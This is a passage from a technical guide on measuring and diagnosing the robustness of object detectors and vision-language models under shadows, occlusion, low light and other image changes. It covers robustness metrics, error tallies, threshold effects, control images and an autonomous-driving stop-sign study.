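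On MMBench, a test of visual questions, the worst of the 133 image changes lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 26.3 points. On MMMU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge and reasoning, the worst change lowered it by only 7.4 points. But compared with giving the model no image, the original image had raised accuracy by 48.2 points on MMBench and only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro. The drop was therefore 55% of the gain from the image on MMBench and 104% on MMMU-Pro, where the model did slightly worse with the changed image than with none.

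### When a model has little accuracy to lose

The tiny drop that Wu and colleagues measured for InternVL3.5 comes from a comparison of five families of vision-language models before and after scene editing. The last column divides the accuracy after editing by the accuracy before:

| Models | Before | After | Drop in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 | 70% |
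| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.7 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.2 | 62% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.7 | 94% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 | 99% |

The relative drop still favors models with little accuracy to lose, since the least accurate models have the smallest relative drops. Qwen3.6 has the largest drop on both measures but is the most accurate family after editing. It is therefore the best choice for a buyer who can choose only one family for difficult scenes.

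Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, make this problem explicit by giving each model two separate scores. Their models predict where road users will move next, from recorded positions and maps instead of images, but the scoring could be applied to vision models. Quality compares a model with a naive one that knows only the car's own past movement. Stability compares it with a copy of itself trained and tested on an ordinary random split of the data. For an error measure $m$, such as the distance between the predicted and true position, both scores use the ratio

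$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{model}}},$$

where the reference is the naive model for quality and the model's own copy for stability. A ratio above 1 means that the model makes smaller errors than the reference. Navarro and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and unfamiliar scenarios, $\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\,\rho_{\text{unseen}}}$, and average it over five error measures. Averaging their published scores over the three kinds of shift gives:

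| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable but by far the least accurate. One combined score would hide this, so it makes sense to report stability and accuracy separately. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so small differences in stability, such as the gap between 0.95 and 0.97, may be partly luck. The naive model's stability score above 1 comes from the split by road layout, where it scored 1.19, probably because many of those roads are easier to predict.

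### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for reference accuracy in another way. They imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop and the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted set. To decide which is more robust, they ask how well ordinary models with the same reference accuracy do on the shifted set. If $\beta(a_0)$ is that expected accuracy, then

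$$\text{effective robustness} = a_1 - \beta(a_0).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% reference accuracy usually score 65% on the shifted set, and those with 90% usually score 77%. A model with 80% reference accuracy that scores 75% on the shifted set then has an effective robustness of +10 points, and a model with 90% that scores 76% has an effective robustness of −1 point.

To estimate $\beta$, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fitted a line through the results of 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The line fitted the results on the rebuilt ImageNet test set almost perfectly. Recht and colleagues found a simpler line for the same two test sets, which predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the original images will score 68.6% on the rebuilt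 set. If it scored 71% instead, its effective robustness would be 2.4 points.

A repair can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, by lowering its reference accuracy more than its shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If $f$ is the model before the repair and $f'$ the model after it,

$$\text{relative robustness} = a_1(f') - a_1(f).$$

In tests on neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for versions of one standard network trained this way, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the original network would have been more accurate on those videos. A useful fix needs positive values on both measures.

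Of the 204 classifiers in that 2020 study, only some of those trained on much more data gained robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Models trained on billions of captioned images have since done far better on at least one of the study's test sets, ImageNet-A.

Effective robustness helps show whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general, but to calculate it on a new set of shadow scenes, a tester would first need to run a dozen or more ordinary detectors on the set. A single line may not fit their results either. On ImageNet-A, models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images score near zero, while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Wei and colleagues add that the relation depends on the models' training data and the reference set the tester uses.

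A report that uses the term "effective robustness" has to give its formula, because papers define the term differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy. The detector in the shadow test scores 87.5% by that definition, whereas a typical model scores zero by the definition of Taori and colleagues.

### Combining many conditions

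Some kinds of image damage are much harder than others, so a plain average mostly reflects the hardest ones. The usual score for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error, corrects for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one kind of damage $c$ with severity levels $s$,

$$CE_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

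where $E$ is the error rate. The mean corruption error averages this over 15 kinds of damage, as Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, explains, and a value above 100 for any of them means more errors than AlexNet made.

A model can get a good score this way just by being accurate on ordinary images. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a relative version that first subtracts each model's error rate on the unchanged images. The two versions can rank models differently. Suppose some damage raises AlexNet's error rate from 40% to 80%, model A's from 20% to 48% and model B's from 8% to 40%. Model B has the better corruption error (50 against 60) but the worse relative one (80 against 70), because its error rate rose by 32 points and model A's by 28, compared with 40 for AlexNet. The plain version is more useful for choosing a model, and the relative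 version for studying what the damage does.

Any average can hide one very bad condition. Worst-condition accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the tested conditions,

$$a_{\text{worst}} = \min_c a_c,$$

and it matters most when a failure is dangerous and the user can't choose the conditions. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMBench, the figures in *VLM-RobustBench* imply an average drop of about 1.9 points over the 133 changes, against 26.3 for the worst. Saxena and colleagues also report how many of the changes cost a model more than a tenth of its original accuracy, which was 3.8% of them in this case.

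The worst result among many conditions is partly due to chance. Suppose a model answers 532 questions under each of 133 harmless changes, and each change randomly turns an average of 2% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The largest of the 133 drops in accuracy would typically be a little over two percentage points. A tester should measure the worst condition again on new scenes before publishing its figure.

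### Scores for boxes and outlines

Image classification has one right or wrong answer per image, but a detector can miss objects, report ones that aren't there, or draw a box in slightly the wrong place. Testers usually measure the placement by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area that the two cover together. A box counts as right if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The tester then sorts all the boxes from most to least confident and calculates precision $P$ and recall $R$ after each one. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

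$$AP = \int_0^1 P(R)\, dR,$$

and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the classes of object, and often over several IoU thresholds as well.

A drop of 11.5 points in mAP can come from more misses, more false alarms, looser boxes or a worse ranking by confidence, so it doesn't mean that the detector lost 11.5% of the pedestrians. mAP can also stay constant when performance in use gets worse. Suppose a shadow lowers the confidence of every box by a third but keeps their order the same. Average precision doesn't change, but a car that brakes only for boxes with a confidence above 0.5 now ignores a pedestrian whose box fell from 0.70 to 0.47. A report should therefore also give the misses and false alarms per image at the confidence threshold the system will use. McNemar's test works on whether the detector found each pedestrian, but mAP needs a bootstrap over the paired scenes.

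The choice of IoU threshold can affect measured accuracy as much as a shadow does. When Wu and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a named object, GPT-5.5 got 80.3% of boxes right at a threshold of 0.5, and the small Qwen3-VL-4B got 80.4%. At 0.95, GPT-5.5 got 15.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B got 26.6%. The InternVL3.5 models got at most 0.5% right at 0.95, so no change to the scene could lower their scores noticeably. With occlusion, testers also have to choose whether to label the whole object or only the visible part. If a van hides the lower 35% of a pedestrian and the detector boxes the visible part perfectly, its IoU with a whole-body label is 0.65, which counts as right at a threshold of 0.5 and as a miss at 0.7.

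Segmentation models mark an object's exact pixels, and their usual score is the average IoU of the marked and true regions. This score falls when the visible region shrinks, even if the number of wrong pixels stays the same. Suppose a pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels, and the model leaves out 600 of them and wrongly adds 200. The IoU is 3,400 / 4,200, or 81%. If a van hides 1,400 of the pedestrian's pixels and the model still leaves out 600 visible pixels and wrongly adds 200, the IoU is 2,000 / 2,800, or 71%. Reporting the number of wrong pixels along with the IoU lets readers separate this effect from a real decline.

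### Accuracy at each severity level

Two detectors can have the same average accuracy over five severity levels and behave very differently. If one scores 90%, 88%, 85%, 60% and 27% as shadows deepen, and the other scores 78%, 75%, 70%, 66% and 61%, both average 70%. The first is better on a street with mostly light shadows, and the second where deep ones are common. A curve of accuracy against severity shows this difference.

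Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, drew such curves for three object detectors of the time. They rendered videos of indoor scenes, each about 300 frames long, in which one property changed gradually. In 441 videos, they raised the strength of all the lamps together. In 211 videos, they put a large object such as a cabinet in front of the target and moved the camera until the whole target was in view. They calculated the visible share of the target by rendering each of these videos again without the blocking object. Average precision rose with brightness up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and then levelled off. It fell steeply once less than half of the target was visible.

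The turning point for visibility is more useful to other testers than the one for brightness, because half visible means the same thing in any scene. A brightness of 0.5 is a position on the range of lamp strengths that Ge and colleagues chose, so testers can't convert it to lux without knowing that range. The visibility curve is flawed, though, because moving the camera also changed the angle from which the detectors saw the target. Ge and colleagues kept the camera far from the target to limit this effect and started with objects in random positions so that it would mostly average out. They also photographed 15 to 22 real objects per property, usually at five levels, and found similar patterns.

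Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of models can change as an image change becomes more severe. They generated about 192,000 pictures with 14 gradual changes, such as snow, fog and a painted style. A standard transformer did better than the other classifiers when the painted style was weak but worse when it was strong. They also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which a model gets it wrong. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many pictures failed at about the same level of a cartoon style, perhaps because the classifiers began to answer "comic book". Dünkel and colleagues recommend publishing accuracy at each severity level instead of one combined number.

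The names of severity levels can't replace measured quantities, because a low level of one change can reduce accuracy more than a high level of another. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the average MMBench accuracy of nine vision-language models by 1.6 points, while the lowest level of glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1 points.

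### When two changes occur together

Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clean scenes, 82% with a shadow, 78% with an occluder and 62% with both. The separate losses of 8 and 12 points would leave 70%, so the result is 8 points worse than they add up to. As a formula, this interaction is

$$a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{shadow}} - a_{\text{occluder}} + a_{\text{clean}} = 62 - 82 - 78 + 90 = -8 \text{ points}.$$

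Adding the drops in percentage points is one of several ways to predict accuracy when both changes are present. If each change instead multiplied the odds of finding the pedestrian by a fixed factor, the expected accuracy with both would be 64.2%, and the shortfall would be 2.2 points rather than 8. But the sum in points has a concrete meaning in a paired test. If neither change ever turns a miss into a success, the shadow alone and the occluder alone can cause new misses in at most 20% of scenes in total. Together they cause new misses in 28%, so there must be at least 8% of scenes where the detector fails only when both are present.

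An interaction is harder to measure than a drop because it combines the sampling errors of four accuracies. With 200 unrelated images per condition, the 95% interval around an interaction of −8 points extends about 11 points either way, so it includes zero. With 1,000 images per condition, the interval extends about 5 points either way and excludes zero.

Testers sometimes compare the combination with the worse of the two single changes instead. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this for robot policies and finds that three combinations cut success to between 9.2% and 12.9%, although the policies did reasonably well under each change alone. It also points out that such a gap doesn't prove an interaction. Here, accuracy with both changes is 62%, which is 16 points below the 78% with the occluder alone, but the shadow by itself accounts for 8 of those points.

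Testers can use paired scenes to count joint failures, as Sawada and Kasahara did for six robot policies. They changed the camera position, lighting, image quality, the robot's starting pose, its motor response and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all together with the same settings. A starting position is an emergent failure if the robot succeeds under each change alone but fails under the combination, and a compensated success if it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under the combination. The two kinds of case cancel out in the averages. In one case, the difference between their rates was too small to distinguish from zero, even though 29.0% of the starting positions had changed outcome in one direction or the other.

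Some compensated successes may be luck, since some of the policies act partly at random. A robot that fails 5% of the time regardless of conditions will fail under at least one of the six single changes from 26% of starting positions, then usually succeed under the combination. Sawada and Kasahara reran the random policies and got similar rates, but chance alone would also produce similar rates each time. Chance is a harder explanation to defend for emergent failures, which made up 75% of all failures under the combination for the policy VLA-JEPA under mild changes.

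Two changes together can also lower accuracy by less than the sum of their separate drops. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), which tests models on questions about text in images, found that adding more kinds of damage did not always increase the accuracy loss proportionally, possibly because the first kind had already destroyed the information the next would have affected. That trial used one model, one dataset and one severity level.

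### How many images are enough

The 95% interval for a single accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent images is approximately

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

OOD-CV has an average of 52 images per factor and class. If a model scores 70% on 52 images, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way, from 58% to 82%, so two models that score 65% and 75% on those images may be equally good. Narrowing the interval to three points either way takes about 900 images, and halving it from there takes four times as many. A tester who splits 1,000 scenes into five severity levels and four kinds of shadow has only 50 scenes in each group, so it is often better to test fewer groups with more scenes in each.

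The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a detector finds all 52 pedestrians, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, even though a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians would find all 52 about 7% of the time. With no misses in 52, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5.6%.

### What a report must state

- The exact model, its task, what counts as a right answer, and any confidence or IoU threshold.
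- How the tester chose the scenes, and how many of them are independent.
- Accuracy on the reference and shifted sets, the four paired counts, and a 95% interval for the drop.
- Misses and false alarms separately, if the model can make both.
- Accuracy at every severity level, in physical units where possible, and in the worst condition.
- The score of a simple baseline, such as guessing or answering without the image.
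- The formula for any combined or relative score, including the models it uses for comparison.

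## Reading the errors to find the cause

Two pedestrian detectors can both lose 11.5 points of accuracy when a tree's shadow crosses the street, yet need different fixes. Suppose detector A still finds the people but stretches their boxes too far along the shadow to count as correct, while detector B draws no boxes for them. Training images with tight boxes around shaded people might fix A. B may need a lower confidence threshold, more training images of people in shade or a better camera, and the accuracy drop doesn't show which.

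### What each kind of error suggests

| Error | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on a shadow | The model takes a dark, upright shape for a person | A threshold that lets through very unsure boxes |
| Miss in the dark | The person hardly differs from the background in the image | A box whose confidence is just below the threshold |
| Occluder's name given for the object | The occluder's features outweigh those of the visible part | A question or label that leaves unclear which object it means |
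| Box stretched to include the shadow | The model finds the person but not the edge of the body | Training labels whose boxes include shadows |
| Motion reported on a still surface | The model follows brightness instead of surfaces | A camera that moved or changed its exposure |
| Track that changes identity behind an occluder | The tracker's record of the person is too short | A detector that misses the person for some time afterwards |
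| Wrong answer with high confidence | A misleading cue that was reliable in training | A wrong label |

Confident errors are a good place to start because they can come from bad labels, and checking a label takes seconds. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) examined the most confident errors by the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Bad labels explained 50 of the top 100 false alarms on background and 30 of the top 100 badly placed boxes. Software finds only some of these faults. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that its methods failed to detect up to 66% of the missing labels they could in principle have recovered.

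A single failure often fits several rows of the table. *NightSteps* (2026), a night-time dataset for predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road, describes a poorly lit pedestrian who passes behind a lamppost. The detections stop immediately, so the lamppost is part of the cause, but the case doesn't show whether the detector would have lost this person in daylight too.

### A tally by condition

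Suppose the pedestrian detector runs on the same 1,000 scenes in four conditions. Each scene contains one pedestrian. The detector can also label cyclists and vehicles, and it reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. These results are invented:

| | Reference | Tree shadow | Low light | Van hides the legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found | 920 | 805 | 805 | 805 |
| Missed: badly placed box | 20 | 120 | 25 | 45 |
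| Missed: wrong label | 10 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Missed: no box | 50 | 60 | 155 | 75 |
| False alarms on background | 40 | 130 | 15 | 45 |

Accuracy falls by 11.5 points in each of the three harder conditions. Under the tree shadow, the model misplaces the box in 100 of the 115 extra misses and gives 90 more false alarms. In low light, it draws no box in nearly all the extra misses and gives fewer false alarms. Behind the van, the most common new error is a wrong label, such as "vehicle" for the visible half of a person.

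A box can be badly placed even when it contains the whole person. If the person is 60 pixels wide and the box is the same height but extends along the shadow to a width of 150 pixels, the IoU is 60/150, or 0.4, which is below the usual minimum of 0.5. Standard scoring counts such a box as both a false alarm and a miss, as *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) explains for underwater detectors. The table counts it only as a miss. A program that sorts predicted boxes would skip the 155 low-light misses because they have no boxes. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) therefore counts missed objects separately.

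In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) made such a tally. They set one of the best detectors of the time to produce one false alarm per ten images, then sorted its 402 false alarms and 148 misses by hand. Most false alarms were on background, mainly vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights. Many of the missed pedestrians were small or partly hidden.

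The small pedestrians were often blurred or badly exposed too, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that low contrast made them hard to detect. But when they measured the contrast of each detection, they found no correlation with the detector's confidence. Blur showed no correlation either, and they concluded that small pedestrians are hard to detect because they have too few pixels.

### Moving the threshold

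A lower confidence threshold lets through more boxes, which means fewer misses and more false alarms. A higher one does the opposite. The balance between the two can therefore change because the model's confidence has shifted, even if it still separates people from background as well as before. The way to check is to move the threshold until the number of false alarms matches the reference condition. Continuing the invented example:

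| Condition and threshold | Pedestrians found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 0.5 | 920 | 40 |
| Low light, 0.5 | 805 | 15 |
| Low light, 0.3 | 910 | 42 |
| Tree shadow, 0.5 | 805 | 130 |
| Tree shadow, 0.7 | 690 | 41 |

In low light, a threshold of 0.3 recovers 105 of the 115 lost pedestrians for about as many false alarms as in plain sun. Most of the apparent blindness was low confidence. Under the tree shadow, misses and false alarms have both increased, and no threshold can undo that, since reducing one increases the other. At an equal number of false alarms, the shadow costs 230 pedestrians, twice as many as the original comparison showed. (The tester should choose the new threshold on separate scenes, or the result will look better than it is.)

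*MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among people, shows the low-light pattern in real images. At night, its detector missed more people, but its precision stayed high. The detector's confidence may have dropped, or image noise may have hidden the people it missed. Lowering the confidence threshold would help to distinguish these causes.

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) found a similar effect of occlusion in two detectors that predate modern neural networks. The detectors gave occluded objects lower confidence, but were no more likely to miss them than other objects when the confidence threshold was low enough to allow about 1.5 false alarms per image.

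All of these checks require the tester to keep the low-confidence boxes. For an error analysis in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji and colleagues (2026) kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.10.

### Correcting one type of error at a time

Counts don't show how much each type of error lowers the score. A false alarm with a confidence of 0.95 does more damage to average precision (AP) than one with 0.15, because it ranks above many right answers. Bolya and colleagues therefore measure the effect directly. Their program, TIDE, uses the labels to correct every error of one type, leaves the others alone and recalculates the score:

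$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP,$$

where $AP$ is the original score and $AP_o$ the score after correction $o$. These are the six types, with the results for Mask R-CNN on COCO, whose original score was 61.7. The IoU is the box's largest overlap with a labelled object of the kind described.

| Type | Definition | Correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the label | 3.3 |
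| Localisation | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the right class | Move the box onto the object | 6.2 |
| Both | IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the box | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that a more confident box has already matched | Delete the box | 0.2 |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box | 4.1 |
| Missed | Undetected object that no classification or localisation error explains | Leave the object out of the count | 7.0 |

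Missed objects lower this detector's score the most, followed by badly placed boxes. With a stricter IoU limit of 0.7, the gain from correcting localisation rises to 18.1 points while the gain from correcting missed objects stays at 7.0, so the choice of limit can change which problem looks most urgent.

The six gains add up to only 22.0 points, although correcting everything at once would raise the score by 38.3, because corrections reinforce one another. For the same reason, Bolya and colleagues measure each correction from the original score. An older COCO tool made the corrections in sequence, which exaggerates the effect of the last one. If a detector has 100 correct boxes, 50 false alarms on background and 50 duplicates, its precision is 50%. Deleting the background false alarms first raises precision by 16.7 points, to 66.7%. Deleting them after the duplicates raises it by 33.3 points,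 from 66.7% to 100%.

By design, TIDE ignores image properties such as lighting, as the survey *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) notes. A tester therefore has to run it separately on the reference, shadow, low-light and occluder images and compare the gains. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones by day and night, uses a similar scheme and also splits the errors by distance. Without that split, an effect of distance could be mistaken for an effect of darkness. *TIVE* (2022) extends the approach to video.

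Hoiem and colleagues' earlier method sorted false alarms into bad placement, confusion with similar objects, confusion with other objects, and background. It handled misses separately, by comparing objects with different properties. One detector's score for aeroplanes fell from 0.49 with no occlusion to 0.23 with slight occlusion and 0.00 with heavy occlusion. Yet detecting occluded objects as easily as unoccluded ones would have raised the overall score by only about 0.05, because heavily occluded objects were rare in the collection. The same improvement would raise the score far more on a test set in which a van hides every pedestrian, but its value on the road depends on how often vans hide pedestrians there.

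### When the same error has different causes

TIDE sorts a detector's outputs, and outputs that look the same can come from faults in different parts of the model. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced the misses of two older detectors back through their internal steps. One of them, Faster R-CNN, proposes about 1,000 regions that may contain an object, adjusts their boxes, classifies them and deletes overlapping ones. The table shows what caused its misses on COCO and on ExDark, a collection of 7,363 photographs taken in low light:

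| Cause of the miss | COCO | ExDark |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed region fitted the object | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| The adjustment spoiled a good box | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Good boxes, all classified as background | 58.2% | 54.0% |
| Good box, classified as another object | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Good box, deleted in favour of a worse one | 7.1% | 13.6% |

Most of the errors that TIDE counts as localisation errors came from the classifier. In one case, the detector had a well-placed box with the right label but deleted it because a badly placed box had higher confidence. This suggests that when boxes stretch along shadows, the part of the detector that adjusts boxes will often be the wrong part to retrain.

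The ExDark column also suggests that an object the detector misses in the dark may still be visible in the image. In over 90% of these misses, the detector had a box in the right place and then misclassified or deleted it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one of 1,000 regions may fit an object by luck, and because the photographs came from websites, where people rarely post pictures too dark to make out. When Miller and colleagues tested the detector on images from robots underground, it had classified good boxes as background in 82.8% of the misses.

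### Control images that test an explanation

Testers can also look for the cause without access to the model's internal steps, by making images for which the possible explanations predict different results. The van in front of the pedestrian's legs could cause misses in at least three ways. The detector may have lost evidence it needs (the legs). The van's wheels and windows may distract it. Or it may rely on background that the van covers, such as the pavement where people usually stand. This is what each explanation predicts:

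| Control image | Lost evidence | Distraction | Reliance on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch over the same part of the body, nothing else covered | As many misses as with the van | Far fewer misses | Far fewer misses |
| Van beside the pedestrian, covering neither the body nor the pavement | No extra misses | Extra misses | No extra misses |
| Whole pedestrian on a plain grey background | No extra misses | No extra misses | Many extra misses |
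| Van alone, no pedestrian | No new false alarms | Perhaps a pedestrian reported on the van | No new false alarms |
| Usual pavement, no pedestrian | No new false alarms | No new false alarms | Pedestrians reported where people usually stand |

The patch has to cover the same part of the body as the van does. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors' miss rates were on average 21.1 points higher when something hid a joint in the lower body, 12.2 points higher for the upper body and 4.7 points higher for the head, so a patch over the face would make lost evidence look unimportant.

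In real results, the extra misses will often have more than one cause. If the van causes 115 extra misses and the patch causes 80, lost evidence probably explains about 80 of the 115, and the van's appearance or the background it covers explains the other 35.

Shadows need slightly different controls. The tester can place the tree's shadow on empty road beside the pedestrian. Any extra misses then can't come from darkness on the body, so they point to distraction or reliance on the background. If the detector reports a pedestrian on the shadow itself, that supports distraction. The tester can also replace the pedestrian with a litter bin and leave the shadow unchanged. If the bin's box also stretches along the shadow, the detector has trouble finding where objects end, whatever the object. If it labels the bin a pedestrian only when the shadow is there, it's using the shadow as evidence of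 a person.

In the elephant study, the model labelled a cat as a zebra. Blanking everything else in the cat's box was enough to correct the label, so the error came from distraction, not lost evidence.

### Objects in unusual surroundings

Reliance on background also causes errors in ordinary photographs. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) searched COCO for pictures that should reveal it. They looked for hard positives, where an object appears without its usual context (a cow on pavement), and hard negatives, where the context appears without the object (a street with no cars).

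To find out what an object's usual context is, they compared areas. For an object $Y$ and a possible context $C$, they calculated

$$A(C, Y) = E[\text{area}(C) - \text{area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ is present}],$$

which is the average extra share of the picture that $C$ covers when $Y$ is there. They treated $C$ as context if this was above 0.05. By that rule, roads are context for cars, grass for cows and dining tables for bowls.

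Madras and Zemel trained classifiers to say whether each of 171 things was present, and for nearly all of them, the hard pictures caused larger errors than average. One hard picture, labeled "car", showed a toy car on a living-room shelf. Judging from the errors they report, the ordinary classifier gave "car" a probability of less than 0.1% there. For a picture of a normal street without cars, it gave "no car" a probability of about 2%. A classifier trained with extra weight on its worst combination of object and context gave the right answer a probability of about 87% for the shelf and 70% for the street.

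The special training helped most on these two pictures. On the 12 kinds of object with the largest gap between hard and ordinary pictures, it raised the average score on the hard pictures from 0.865 to 0.911. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture with the object above a random one without it. When Madras and Zemel defined context by a picture's captions instead, the score rose only from 0.826 to 0.849. On an artificial test with birds pasted onto land or water, the score rose from 0.691 to 0.929, so pasted backgrounds can make a repair look much better than it is.

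Models that did better on hard positives also tended to do worse on hard negatives. A tester needs both kinds of picture because a model can improve on cars without roads just by answering "car" more often, which is the threshold effect again. These photographs are also not paired, so the object can differ along with its surroundings, as when the car in a living room is a toy.

### What a heat map can show

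A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Some methods calculate how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others display a transformer's attention weights, which determine how strongly it combines information from different patches of the image. Even if the map for a missed pedestrian is brightest on a tree's shadow, the shadow may not have caused the miss.

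The main objection is that a map can look convincing without showing what caused the answer. It marks a place, so a bright area where the shadow crosses the coat could mean that the model used the shadow's edge, the coat's outline or both. Attention weights can also mislead because later layers of the network may discard what an earlier layer combined. Some maps may mostly trace the edges in the image, whatever the model has learned. Testers can check for this by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the map still outlines the pedestrian, it is weak evidence of how the trained model works.

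Defenders of heat maps can reply that a map helps testers choose what to test next. Suppose the maps for 100 missed pedestrians all highlight the shadow. The tester removes the highlighted part of the shadow from each image and, in a separate copy, makes an equally large change elsewhere. If the first edit restores 60 detections and the second restores five, the shadow helped cause many of the misses. One type of heat map already uses a similar method. It covers each patch of the image in turn and records how far the model's confidence falls, although the covering itself can confuse a model.

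This reply is right, but it means that most of the evidence comes from the edited images. A map without such a test is a reason to investigate, and a few hand-picked maps are barely a reason to do so. A tester who wants to use maps as evidence should make them for every image in the set and report how often the brightest area falls on the person, the shadow or the background.

### A stop sign behind an ambulance

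In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached the sign at 30 mph while five detectors trained on COCO looked for it. The researchers averaged the five detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level.

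They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{v\,r}{3.6} + \frac{v^2}{250 f},$$

where $v$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. For a dry road they used 25.55 metres. One set of tests combined five weather and sun settings at three levels each with four degrees of occlusion, giving $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios had harsher conditions and more kinds of obstruction, including altered signs.

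The detectors passed in a significant portion of the scenarios. Of the weather and sun settings, fog and a low sun did the most harm. These are five of the failures that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail:

| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Same ambulance, rain at night | About 0 | 12.5 m |
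| Same ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |

In the ambulance scenarios, the occluder explains most of the delay, although Vassilev and colleagues emphasise how several difficulties add up. With the occluder alone, recognition came only at 13.5 metres, and the worst weather reduced that distance by only another metre or two. The rainy scenarios are more dangerous than the test results suggest, because the test used the dry stopping distance. With the study's own figure for wet asphalt, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres.

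A single detector can also pull the average down. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.90 and the fifth falls below 0.20, the average can be 0.72. The researchers therefore also report the spread of the five values, and a wide spread means that the detectors disagree. A narrow spread doesn't always mean that they are right. As the car neared the altered sign, the average dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 and the spread narrowed because the detectors agreed in missing the sign.

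The ambulance scenarios don't show whether the detectors failed because the ambulance hid too much of the sign or because its appearance affected their output. Testing with a plain panel of the same shape, or with the same ambulance parked beside the sign, would help to separate these causes. The results are also limited because the main tests used one kind of object and CARLA's images are not photorealistic and have no motion blur.

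Vassilev and colleagues also made two real drives, with a human at the wheel and a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. At 25 mph, the detectors' average confidence was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, it was above 0.75 from 28 metres, fell suddenly from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The researchers treat the fall as instability in the detectors, but it could also have happened because the person covered most of the sign from the camera's position. Measuring how much of the sign was hidden in each frame would show whether that was the case.

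## Testing models that answer questions or control robots

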